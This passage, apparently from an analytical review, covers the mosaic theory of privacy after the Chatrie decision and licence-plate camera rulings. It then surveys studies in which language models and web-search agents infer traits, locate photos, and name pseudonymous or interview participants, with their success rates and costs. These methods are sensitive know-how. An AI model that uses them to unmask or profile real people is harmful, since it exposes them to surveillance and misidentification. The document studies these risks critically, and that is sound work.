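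The remaining answer was that officials had picked two hours out of a database that covered nearly everything its users did. Kagan saw the danger in the government's ability to reach all of those users' movements, which gave it a "virtual panopticon", a term taken from a prison design in which guards can watch every cell. Being able to choose the useful hours with hindsight was, in her view, "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit on its intrusive powers."

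### Did the mosaic theory survive?

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's note, suggests that the decision may mean "the practical end" of the mosaic theory. There is a good case for this, because judges no longer have to add up days of phone-location data, and the majority's remarks about the rug and about searches being good or bad from the start apply well beyond phones. Alito similarly read the new rule as requiring a warrant for any phone-location information police get from a third party, however brief or innocuous the request.

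In form, this is close to the source rule Kerr proposed after *Carpenter*, under which looking at a single entry in a protected type of record is a search. But Kerr's recent book left geofence data unprotected because users voluntarily give it to Google, according to the law professor Matthew Tokson in Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026). In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the opinion "surprising" and said people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

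On another reading, the Court kept the concern about aggregation but applied it to the database that police can reach instead of the data they take. The best evidence is that the majority left *Knotts* standing, so police may still follow a car on public roads for a few hours without a warrant. Gorsuch asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should be different from having an officer tail him for as long. The database explains the difference, and the list of sensitive destinations does not, since an officer tailing someone would see the psychiatrist's office too. An officer has to choose whom to follow beforehand and cannot go back to follow someone last Tuesday, but Location History had already recorded everyone who used it, typically 720 times a day. Tokson takes a similar view in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision*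 (2026), arguing that duration should not matter for retrospective surveillance because people's entire lives are open to it.

This reading also has weaknesses. Kagan said the database made her approach "all the more" sensible, which suggests she thought the approach could stand without it. She also distinguished *Knotts* on the ground that phones go into homes, where the Court had held in 1984 that using even a simple beeper can be a search. She added that people use Location History as a personal journal. A judge could rely on either point without considering aggregation.

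The second reading still explains more of the opinion. *Chatrie* relies on *Carpenter*, which depends on how complete a record phones create. The Court no longer asks how much of that record the police took. But if protection depends on how much the database covers, judges will eventually have to decide how comprehensive a database must be, and Kagan's footnote does not help them decide.

People could lose protection from some surveillance on either reading. Tokson's example is a hidden camera on a utility pole. An officer may lawfully photograph a house from the pavement, but filming it for months may be different, and Tokson thinks the Court went too far in suggesting that duration never counts. The camera records only one address, and only after police install it, so it isn't a database of everyone's past either. The resident in the invented city has the same problem, because an investigator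 might gather the resident's remarks from several forums and a greyhound rescue page, none of which is like Location History.

### Where the third-party doctrine now stops

The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by turning Location History on. Only about a third of Google's account holders had done so, which suggested that people could manage without it. Kagan responded that Google prompted users repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone also requires some kind of opt-in. She concluded that people do not share private information with third parties merely by using their phones in ordinary ways.

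Alito asked whether that reasoning would also require police to get a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or log of payments on Venmo, a money-transfer app. He thought all three fell squarely within the third-party doctrine, yet they can reveal as much about a person's life as location data. Card payments may show which church someone gives money to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist. Alito added that one company may now provide a person's phone service, maps, payments and shopping, and has reasons to combine the data, which would make it harder to distinguish between types of record. No other justice joined this part of his dissent.

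Search history seems the easier of his examples. Typing a query is an ordinary use of a phone, and a list of someone's searches resembles the emails, photographs and calendars that Kagan said users reasonably regard as their own. Payment logs are harder because, although paying a friend by phone is just as ordinary, the log can contain the same facts as the checks in *Miller*, which the Court did not overrule. A judge would have to explain why a payment made through an app deserves more protection than one made by check.

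Commentators disagree about how far the decision goes. Tokson describes the third-party doctrine as "on life support" and expects *Chatrie* to protect much of what people do online. Just Security calls the ruling "narrow and incremental", noting that the Court has never fully explained why bank records differ from location records and did not address data the government buys. The narrower account describes what the Court decided more accurately, since the holding covers only phone location. Tokson's prediction relies on the Court's reasoning, which is much broader.

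### Gorsuch's property route

Gorsuch would have avoided most of these questions by asking whether the government had searched something that belonged to Chatrie. The Fourth Amendment protects "papers, and effects", and he cited evidence that people in the founding era used "effects" to mean almost any personal property. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete his Location History, Google had promised to guard it against unauthorized access, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. For Gorsuch, the data still belonged to Chatrie even though Google had a right to use it, just as a car still belongs to its owner when a valet has the keys. In his view, the government searched the data when it made Google look through it, and again when officers examined the results.

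Quantity would be irrelevant under this approach, because reading even one line of someone's diary would count as a search. Alito objected that the police never received Chatrie's files, only a spreadsheet Google had made from them of facts about where phones had been, and that nobody owns such facts. He suggested that if Chatrie had written a memoir about the robbery, police could ask the proofreader whether it placed him at the credit union. Gorsuch had an answer in this case, since the government had compelled Google to go through the data. But the objection shows that property rights give limited protection against inference, because owning a record does not mean owning every conclusion that others can draw from facts they learned elsewhere.

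No other justice adopted Gorsuch's property-based approach, even though Chatrie's lawyers had made it their lead argument. Tokson thinks that property law is too unsettled to rely on and that a strict version of the approach would leave browsing records and much medical data unprotected. By contrast, MS NOW's *The Supreme Court stood up for privacy* criticizes the majority for describing the records as the user's own but refusing to decide the case on that basis.

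### Licence-plate readers after *Chatrie*

According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court’s New Katz* (2026), the lawyer John Wrench argues that the justices have settled on a version of the *Katz* test guided by founding-era principles but still apply it through a mixture of considerations with no fixed order of importance. His argument is a reason to expect disagreement in the lower courts, because judges who emphasize different passages of *Chatrie* can reach different results.

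They soon did so over automated licence-plate readers, cameras that photograph passing cars and store the plate numbers for later searches. These cameras are a good test of the two readings. Each photograph shows a car on a public road, which *Knotts* left unprotected, and the cameras miss much of any journey. But the stored images let police look up the past movements of drivers whom nobody suspected at the time. In September 2026, a federal district court held that police had not conducted a search by using cameras supplied by the company Flock, according to Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026).

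On October 1, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, reached the opposite conclusion and threw out Flock evidence against Melisa Kyle in a methamphetamine case. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and described Flock searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice". She held that officers need a warrant for some of these searches. Her decision does not bind other judges, but it departed from earlier rulings, which had consistently allowed the searches because the cameras do not follow people minute by minute. By November 10, both federal and state courts had ruled against warrantless Flock searches, according to *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026).

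The issue is also before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Sturdivant*. Crocker (2026), in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, describes a brief filed there on November 9 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, both civil liberties groups. The groups emphasize how large and interconnected the camera networks are. That argument is strong if *Chatrie* is about the reach of a database, but much weaker if the decision only removed a time limit for phone records. Even judges who accept the argument will have to say how many cameras are enough, which the Massachusetts court could not do in *McCarthy*.

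## What language models have been shown to infer

Judges from *Halkin* to *Chatrie* argued about what to do when combined information reveals more than its parts, but none measured how much more. Since 2023, researchers have run tests that come closer to measuring this. They give a language model people's writing, ask it for a trait or a name, and compare its answer with one they already have or can check.

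Some of these tests do not bear on the mosaic theory. Applied to language models, the theory is about what a model can learn from many texts by the same person, or by connecting texts from different sources. In the hook-turn example, GPT-4 used only a single remark and its own background knowledge.

### The 2023 study of Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, choosing communities where people were likely to reveal personal details. They read the comments themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight traits, including age, location and income. They then gave each person's comments to nine models and measured how often the models' guesses matched the labels the researchers were quite certain of. GPT-4 did best, matching the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its top three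 guesses 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses matched most often on sex (97.8%) and least often on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2% and age at 78.3%. The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimated that the model was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper.

The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers, and nobody asked the Reddit users whether those readers were right. The readers rated nearly three-quarters of their labels at the two easiest of five difficulty levels, and comments at the easiest level often state the trait outright. GPT-4 still agreed with the readers on 69.2% of the hardest labels, but there were at most 23 of them.

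A second run, done after commercial software had deleted place names and other identifying details, gives better evidence of inference. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, so the model must have located many people from dialect, local habits or other context that the software had left in.

The study provides less evidence about whether models combine clues from several comments. Profiles averaged about eleven comments, but the researchers did not compare the whole profile with its most revealing comment. Someone might reveal their city in one remark about a hook turn and write the other ten comments about television.

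Later researchers have asked people for their actual traits, or used accounts whose owners had made their names public. They have also given models web search, so a model can identify a person from a description. The models are now several generations newer than GPT-4.

### Single texts and photographs

Most short texts reveal less than the hook turn did. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on more than a million Reddit comments whose writers had stated their gender, age, country or personality type elsewhere on the site. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The classifiers beat a baseline of always guessing the most common answer by about 0.25 for gender, being American and being under 25,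 and by 0.20 to 0.23 for personality traits.

These gains are smaller than they sound. In a group split evenly between men and women, always guessing "male" scores about 0.33 and tossing a coin scores about 0.5, so a classifier that gains 0.25 over always guessing "male" is still not far above a coin toss. The researchers also reported only the communities that had looked promising in earlier rounds, and some comments stated the commenter's gender outright, with phrases like "I'm a single male". Still, the study suggests that even a very simple program can pick up a faint signal of gender in ordinary comments.

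Wang and colleagues surveyed how well people anticipate such inferences. Each participant judged four snippets, each revealing one trait. On average, participants spotted the trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They spotted location most often (67%) and occupation least often (21%), and they often expected inferences that the snippet did not support. When they tried to rewrite a snippet to hide the trait, they succeeded in 28% of cases, while ChatGPT succeeded in 50%.

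One snippet described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but a model could still work out the city from the remaining details. A participant hid the location better by calling it a "local ghost story spot" and replacing the monarch with a man. Hiding a location can require finding every clue that points to it, and most participants only changed the wording.

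The snippets were synthetic, so this doesn't show how well people would judge their own writing. The closest study of that question is *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, in which 18 regular ChatGPT users looked at 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. They were more curious than alarmed, and their discomfort came mainly from inferences that misrepresented them or that they thought were unnecessary. They were also less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. But the researchers didn't ask them to predict the inferences beforehand, so it's unclear how many would have surprised them.

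Photographs can reveal a location in the same way, though a language model isn't always the best tool for finding it. The system in *Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leads the standard benchmarks without a language model. It compares a picture with photographs and street-view images whose locations are known. Those benchmarks include some recognizable landmarks, which make the task easier. To test reasoning from the surroundings, *Not Where You Think* (2026) assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world and screened out the ones that looked like landmarks.

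*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) had models combine their analyses of three photographs from one social media post. GPT-5's median error was 2.2 kilometres, and 78% of its estimates fell within 25 kilometres. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of 3.4 kilometres, with 88% of its estimates within 25 kilometres. A median error of this size is enough to identify a town or district, but seldom a street. Judging by the percentages, the test may have used only eight or nine posts per model. These results alone do not show how much the second and third photographs added. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models that can read images, using tasks that included linking one person's traits across pictures and text. It concluded that a model's reasoning contributes more to the privacy risk than its ability to see what is in a picture.

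### Chat histories with the disclosures removed

Long chat histories allow a better test, because they contain many texts by one person and researchers can ask that person for the right answers. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and fill in a survey. The histories held 1.24 million user messages, and 34.5% of these contained personal information, most often about work, education or daily habits. The researchers had a model remove messages in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, to infer three traits of 1,057 users from the rest. It received these F1 scores:

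| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer | Simpler classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model clearly beat the simpler classifier on country and gender but barely beat it on age. The country score is less impressive than it looks because, among these four countries, anyone who writes in Portuguese is almost certainly Brazilian. Place names may also have remained in the messages. The paper's introduction describes removing them, but according to its methods section, the software that found them only counted disclosures, and the filter that removed messages did not check for locations. A request for a good dentist in Lagos, for example, may have stayed in a user's history.

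Zaman and Garimella also measured how much of a user's message history the model needed, by giving it the first 5%, then the first 10%, and so on. For gender and country, the first 5% was typically enough for a correct answer that did not change afterwards. For age, the median was 70%. Age therefore fits the mosaic idea best, since the model seems to have needed a lot of accumulated evidence, but age is also the trait on which the model had the smallest advantage over a simple program. The early answers on gender and country may also depend on combining messages, because 5% of a long history can be dozens of messages. The researchers did not test whether a single message would have been enough.

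The study repeated the exercise for 212 of the Indian users with their Google searches and their YouTube searches and viewing. The ChatGPT history was the best source for age, education and voting preference, while the search records were better for gender, religion and income. Someone who held both could presumably build a fuller profile than from either alone. But the model was given each record separately, so the study doesn't show whether combining them would reveal anything new.

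### Clues and stereotypes

A complaint about hook turns is a real clue because it points to the same city no matter who makes it. A model can also guess from stereotypes about groups. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's explanations for its answers and found that the model repeatedly treated technical topics as a sign of being male, technical skill as a sign of being Western, fluent English as a sign of being American, and contemporary interests as a sign of being young.

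The model's mistakes were consistent with its explanations, though a model's explanation is not proof of how it reached an answer. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, and failed to identify the country of about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians. In one run it named a country outside the four in the study 124 times, and 113 of those answers were the United States or the United Kingdom. It did not identify the correct age bracket for any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

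Stereotypes can still produce good average scores. About two-thirds of the users were men, so a model that labels everyone a man will usually be right without using any information about the individual.

This matters for mosaics because adding unsupported guesses makes a profile more detailed but less likely to be true. In the resident's case, the tram line, the greyhound and the Portuguese each provide evidence that rules out most of the city. Suppose a model also assumes that the resident is a man because they work nights. That adds a detail to the profile but no evidence, and if the resident is a woman, the model will search among the wrong people.

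Published success rates can include correct guesses as well as inferences from clues in the text. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a privacy tool had replaced "my wife" with "a family member". ChatGPT still inferred that the writer was married, reasoning that people with families are often old enough to be married. Almost everyone has a family member, so the phrase is weak evidence of marriage, but the researchers counted the rewrite as a failure because ChatGPT's answer was right.

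However, a model cannot identify someone by name from a stereotype alone. If it picks the right person out of thousands, it has usually used a detail specific to that person or information about them memorized during training.

### Naming people on the open web

Lermen and colleagues did the most informative work on naming people. One of their tests used 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. The researchers removed names, usernames and personal links from summaries of the users' posts, then gave the summaries to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly, a recall of 67%, and 25 incorrectly, so its precision was 90%. It gave no name for nearly all the others. The cost was $1 to $4 per person. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%, and precision between 72% and 90%.

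These users were easier to find than most people who post under a pseudonym. They had chosen to reveal their names, so they had less reason to be careful about what they wrote. The summaries also kept the names of institutions and of people connected to the user, and searching for a colleague's name can lead to the right company page. The resident's posts contain no such names.

Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for the general public than in their tests, but they argue that their rate of wrong guesses should still hold, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an ordinary user. That is plausible for a system that gives no name when its confidence is low. But if few of the people it searches for can be found, many of the names it returns can be wrong even when its rate of wrong guesses is low.

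The researchers also tried the agent on people who were meant to be anonymous. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had published interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. Of the 125 scientists in the collection, 33 had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers compared the interviews with academic records and judged nine of the names correct. Nobody could confirm the matches because the participants' identities are secret.

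Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, identified six scientists in the same collection, as Tianshi Li had done earlier. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed descriptions of their work under their own names. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other kinds of work, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is a better guide to the risk for an ordinary professional who gives one interview, although it counts only matches the researchers could verify.

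### Matching two sets of accounts

An agent on the open web depends on a search engine, which makes it hard to tell how much the model contributes to the result. Lermen and colleagues therefore also ran tests with a fixed pool of candidates. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, using the procedure of summarizing, searching, reasoning and scoring confidence.

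For comparison, they adapted the best-known older method, which its inventors had used to link supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public reviews on the film site IMDb. The adapted version compared people on a list of 332 items, such as employers, schools and cities, and gave more weight to rare ones. Requiring a fixed level of precision makes the methods comparable, because each then has to find as many people as it can while making the same share of mistakes:

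| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search followed by a model's reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning step matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. Similarity search can shortlist the right person, but it often ranks someone else with a similar career first. A model can compare the two profiles and detect that the dates don't fit.

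The older method did so badly partly because it was designed for neat tables of ratings. Ko and colleagues compared it with language models on such data. They took a few ratings from each of 1,000 users in the Netflix records, altered some of the scores and dates, and tested whether each method could identify the user. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, the older method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the older method were both right 98% to 99% of the time. Models therefore have some advantage when there is little evidence, but their larger advantage is that they can work from ordinary writing, which used to require a person.

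The task gets harder as candidates are added, but more slowly than one might expect. When Lermen and colleagues enlarged the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. With similarity search alone, it fell from 48% to 27%. Extending the first trend gives about 45% for a million candidates and about 27% for 100 million, but these projections go far beyond the data. Also, everyone the researchers were looking for had an account in the pool, which a real investigator could not assume.

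### How much extra details help

Two of these experiments measured how much additional details help with matching. Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the site's main film community and in smaller ones. They tried to match each person's activity in the main community to their activity in the smaller ones, using only the films they had discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A list of ten films and someone's opinions of them can be nearly unique, even when each film is too popular to identify anyone by itself.

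That comparison is between different people, and heavy posters may be easier to match for other reasons. Ko and colleagues avoided this problem in the Netflix test by varying the number of ratings drawn from the same users. GPT-5's success rate rose from 79% with two ratings to 95% with four, 97% with six and 99% with eight. This is clear evidence for the mosaic claim, although the pool was small and always contained exactly one right answer.

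Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users by date, leaving a one-year gap, and mixed the later comments with those of 5,000 other people. Their strongest method still matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. Someone who abandons an account and opens a new one may therefore remain recognizable from what they like to talk about.

Ko and colleagues also built tasks that required combining two sources. Each task used two invented tables of ten people, with one person appearing in both under different labels. When the researchers asked for that person without naming anyone, GPT-5 succeeded in 80% to 90% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 85% to 100%. When they asked only an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still identified the person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%. Matching is easy with ten people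 per table, and there were only 20 cases of each kind, but the results show that a model can identify someone even when its user isn't trying to identify anyone.

The case most like the resident's came from ordinary chat logs. Ko and colleagues pooled 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, masked the names and email addresses, and gave them to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic, a role and the timing of some events, none of which would have been enough alone. Most of the other conversations narrowed the search only to a broad group of people.

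They had more success with the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. After removing histories in which people had searched for their own names, they picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and corroborated ten identities. Because they chose histories that looked promising, this result can't be used to estimate the risk to AOL's users in general.

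### When the model already knows the person

Wen and Li's main test, published in October 2026, is the newest and the best at separating search from memory. They found 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, collected facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write an invented interview with each person. After removing the names, they tested whether 15 setups of different models could identify each speaker. The best five were right about 47% to 48% of the time.

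Three of the models, all of which anyone can download, still named between 15% and 28% of the people with web search turned off. With search on, one of them, Kimi K3, searched for the person's name before it appeared in any result in nearly half of the cases it got right. When the researchers reran those cases without search, it still got 81% of them right. The model had evidently encountered these people in training and recognized them from the interview. Most pseudonymous posters have much less written about them, so a model would have to find them by searching.

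In the six strongest setups, 89% to 97% of the answers the models marked as high confidence were correct. An attacker could keep only these answers and still have a long list of names. But when a model failed to identify someone whose name was in its search results, it usually named another person, who would then be wrongly linked to the interview.

Removing more names offers limited protection. Wen and Li masked the remaining names of people, places and organizations in 143 interviews that at least one setup had solved. At least one setup still solved 85% of them. The speaker's role, a project and a span of years were often enough together. Replacing such details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but several models flagged the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. On the original versions of these interviews, accuracy was 42% for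 GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, and 95% for GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026.

### From a name to a profile

An investigator who already has a name can use a model to gather facts about that person. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists and had it find everything it could about them. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected an average of 96 facts per person, and human checkers found 93% of them correct. Human experts given the same task found 15 facts each, all correct, in about 18 minutes. The paper advertises accuracy above 90% in under ten minutes for less than $3. The GPT-4o version met those figures, collecting 70 facts in about five minutes, but the Gemini version took about 21 minutes.

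Chen and colleagues sort what the agent finds into facts stated on a page, facts implied by one source, and "mosaic" conclusions that no single source contains. In their example of a mosaic, someone posts a screenshot of a conference acceptance with the name hidden and mentions good food near campus in another post. The site shows the person's city, the city has only one university, and the conference's list of accepted papers supplies the name. The researchers surveyed sixty people, who rated this kind of inference as the most invasive.

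The 93% figure covers all three kinds together, so it doesn't measure how reliable the mosaic conclusions are on their own, and those seem the most likely to be wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that there are more pages about computer scientists than about most people. Even so, the average computer scientist's profile contained about seven wrong facts, and a landlord would have to check all 96 facts to find them.

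## How to measure what combining data adds

Most published success rates, such as the 93% for Chen and colleagues' profiles, do not show how much a model gains from combining items. The mosaic theory concerns the difference between what items reveal together and what they reveal separately, so a test of it has to measure both.

### Aggregation gain

The aggregation gain is how much better someone can infer a sensitive fact from all the items together than from the most revealing single item. In terms of accuracy:

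*gain = accuracy using all the items − accuracy using the best single item*

If a model identifies people's home cities 86% of the time from whole profiles and 80% of the time from the most revealing comment in each, combining the data adds 6 percentage points. In the hook-turn case, it added nothing.

Accuracy depends partly on which model does the reading. Information theory offers a definition that depends only on how the items and the fact are related:

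*gain = I(S; X₁, …, Xₙ) − maxᵢ I(S; Xᵢ)*

S is the sensitive fact, such as whether the resident has cancer. X₁ to Xₙ are the items, here the resident's posts, and Xᵢ is any one of them. The mutual information I(S; X) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about S on average, and "max" means the largest such amount for any single item. These amounts are measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

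Two coin flips show how large the gain can be. Two fair coins are flipped, and S is whether they landed differently (their exclusive-or). Either coin alone gives 0 bits of information about S, so a guess is still right only half the time. Seeing both coins gives 1 bit, which determines S and raises accuracy by 50 percentage points. This is a counterexample to Judge Sentelle's remark in the GPS litigation that parts worth nothing still add up to nothing.

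Company records can come close to this when a code links two files. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of one file that matches customer numbers to names and another that matches them to purchases. Neither file alone reveals anything about a named person's health. Someone who has both, along with a third file listing insurance claims, can tell that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

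Researchers should choose the best single item without looking at the answers, using something such as the model's confidence in each guess. Suppose a profile has eleven comments, none of which reveals anything about the writer's sex, and a model guesses the writer's sex from each one. The chance that at least one guess is right is more than 99.9%. A researcher who picked the best comment by checking which guesses were right would conclude that a single comment almost always reveals the writer's sex and that combining comments adds nothing.

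A person can also be exposed when the gain is low. If someone names their home town in ten different posts, the gain is zero because any one of those posts already reveals where they live.

### How many people fit the description

The resident's posts can be put into numbers by inventing a share of the city's 8 million people for each remark and assuming that the traits are independent:

| Remark | Share of residents | Bits | People who still match |
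|---|---|---|---|
| Works nights | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 800,000 |
| Lives along the tram line | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 40,000 |
| Speaks Portuguese at home | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 800 |
| Keeps a greyhound | 1 in 40 | 5.3 | 20 |
| Has a young child | 1 in 5 | 2.3 | 4 |

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so picking one person out of 8 million takes 22.9 bits. The five remarks provide 20.9 bits before rounding. The other 2 bits are needed to distinguish among the four people who still match, and the greyhound rescue group's photograph could easily provide them. The most revealing remark, about speaking Portuguese, provides about 5.6 bits alone and leaves 160,000 people. Combining all five remarks therefore adds about 15.3 bits.

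These are the bits for this particular resident. Mutual information is an average over everyone in the city. Most people do not speak Portuguese at home, so learning whether a random person speaks it there yields about 0.14 bits on average. A study that reports only averages can therefore miss how exposed unusual people are.

Real traits are seldom independent. If 1 in 5 Portuguese speakers lives along the tram line, instead of 1 in 20, then 16 people match instead of four, and the remarks provide 18.9 bits of information. Correlation can also make someone easier to find. If only 1 in 80 night workers keeps a greyhound, the expected number of matches falls to two. The general rule is to multiply by the share of people who have each trait among those who match all the previous traits, not among everyone in the city.

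A language model can estimate those shares. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025) introduced a method called BRANCH, which *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) summarizes. The model picks out the disclosures in a text that population statistics might cover, orders them, and identifies which depend on which. It then estimates each share from what it learned in training, and software multiplies the shares by the population size. The 2025 paper's prompts include an instruction to ignore facts about anyone other than the writer. The result is only as accurate as these estimates, and the model's training data may have included few statistics on, for example, greyhound ownership among night workers.

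A person is k-anonymous if the available information fits at least k people. A large k does not always keep a sensitive trait secret. If someone knew that the resident was one of 40 patients in the hospital's cancer ward, k would be 40, but they would still know the resident had cancer. Computer scientists therefore also use l-diversity, which requires the matching people to have at least l different values of the sensitive trait.

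Identifying someone and inferring their illness are also separate steps, and the chances of getting each one right multiply. If a reader of the posts picks one of the four matching people at random, and half of all people who visit a hospital every three weeks are having chemotherapy, the reader has a 1 in 8 chance of being right about both.

### Base rates

When a model infers that someone has a rare trait, it is wrong more often than its test results suggest. Suppose an agency runs a model on a million people's posts to find those with a condition that affects 1% of them. The model flags 90% of the people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). It would then flag 9,000 people who have the condition and 49,500 who don't, so about 85% of the people it flags would not have the condition.

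The model correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 people with the condition and wrongly flags 49,500 (5%) of the 990,000 without it. Precision is therefore about 15%.

The model is about 95% accurate, but answering "no" for everybody would be 99% accurate. Under the first definition of aggregation gain, a useful set of posts could therefore appear worse than none. The definition in bits avoids this problem, since the flags remove about two-fifths of the uncertainty about who has the condition.

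Checking the flagged people against a second source can greatly improve precision. If the second source has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 8,100 correct flags and 2,475 wrong ones remain. Precision rises to 77%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. But the sources may share their mistakes. If someone drives their father to a hospital every third Tuesday, a forum post and a location record could both place them there, and the second source would make the agency more confident without making it more accurate.

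### The search for a threshold in location data

If a model's accuracy rises as it gets more data, a graph of that rise might show judges where a mosaic forms. *When Enough Is Enough*, a 2014 paper by Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, proposed that location records become a mosaic once they support predictions above a certain accuracy. The paper included no new experiment. Its most striking evidence came from a study in which Yaniv Altshuler and others inferred traits from people's phone data. Accuracy in predicting ethnicity was flat for about five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after about 27 weeks. Accuracy in predicting whether someone was born in America climbed at around 20 days, and accuracy in identifying a person's partner improved sharply after five days.

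Bellovin and colleagues suggested looking for the point where such a curve bends sharply upward, because after that police learn more from each extra day than before. They illustrated this with a graph they called "utterly made up", and placed the mosaic at about 108 hours, where the bend was sharpening fastest. But in their figures the curve bends even more sharply at 120 hours, so the choice seems arbitrary. Combining data can also matter without such a bend. In the Netflix test, most of GPT-5's improvement came with the first few extra ratings, so there would be no mosaic under this rule.

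They also set 50% as the accuracy above which a prediction violates privacy, a threshold they derived from l-diversity. If a model gives a 40% probability that a suspected dealer picked up drugs in San Francisco, they treat the truth as hidden between two possibilities, but no longer hidden once the probability exceeds 50%. This threshold ignores base rates. Where 60% of adults are married, a model with no data about someone can guess that they are married and exceed it. If location data raised the probability that someone has a rare illness from 1% to 40%, it would reveal a great deal, but the prediction would stay below the threshold.

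Their best-known number is one week, which they proposed as an upper limit, in the average case, on tracking someone without a warrant. They based it on research showing that people's movements are regular. One study put the potential predictability of those movements at 93%, and another found that a person's current location is a good predictor of their location in exactly a week. These studies measure how well location can be predicted, not how much tracking it takes to infer something private. A week of tracking would record at most one of the resident's hospital visits, and it takes three visits, or about six weeks, to show a regular three-week interval. Other private facts can be inferred from much less than a week of tracking, and a single night at a women's shelter may be enough to reveal one.

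Kerr objected that the one-week line did not fit earlier versions of the mosaic theory, according to The Living Library's summary of the dispute, *How Long Is Too Long?* His objection seems right about *Maynard*, where the court was concerned with what a month of trips reveals about someone's life. Bellovin replied in a blog post, *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), quoting *Maynard* to argue that the theory had always been about what observations imply. He called the one-week figure tentative and agreed that whether courts should adopt the theory was a separate question.

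Since *Chatrie*, courts no longer need to count days of phone-location data, but a court considering licence-plate cameras might still want a threshold. The 2014 paper describes an experiment that could supply one. Researchers would list the intrusive questions police might ask, train a model on people similar to the suspect, and plot its accuracy on each question as the data grows. Bellovin and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this, because nobody can list every question in advance and the result would change with the training data and the algorithm. They thought any threshold would need re-examining every few years. A general-purpose language model makes the list even harder to draw up, since police can ask it anything.

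### What current benchmarks measure

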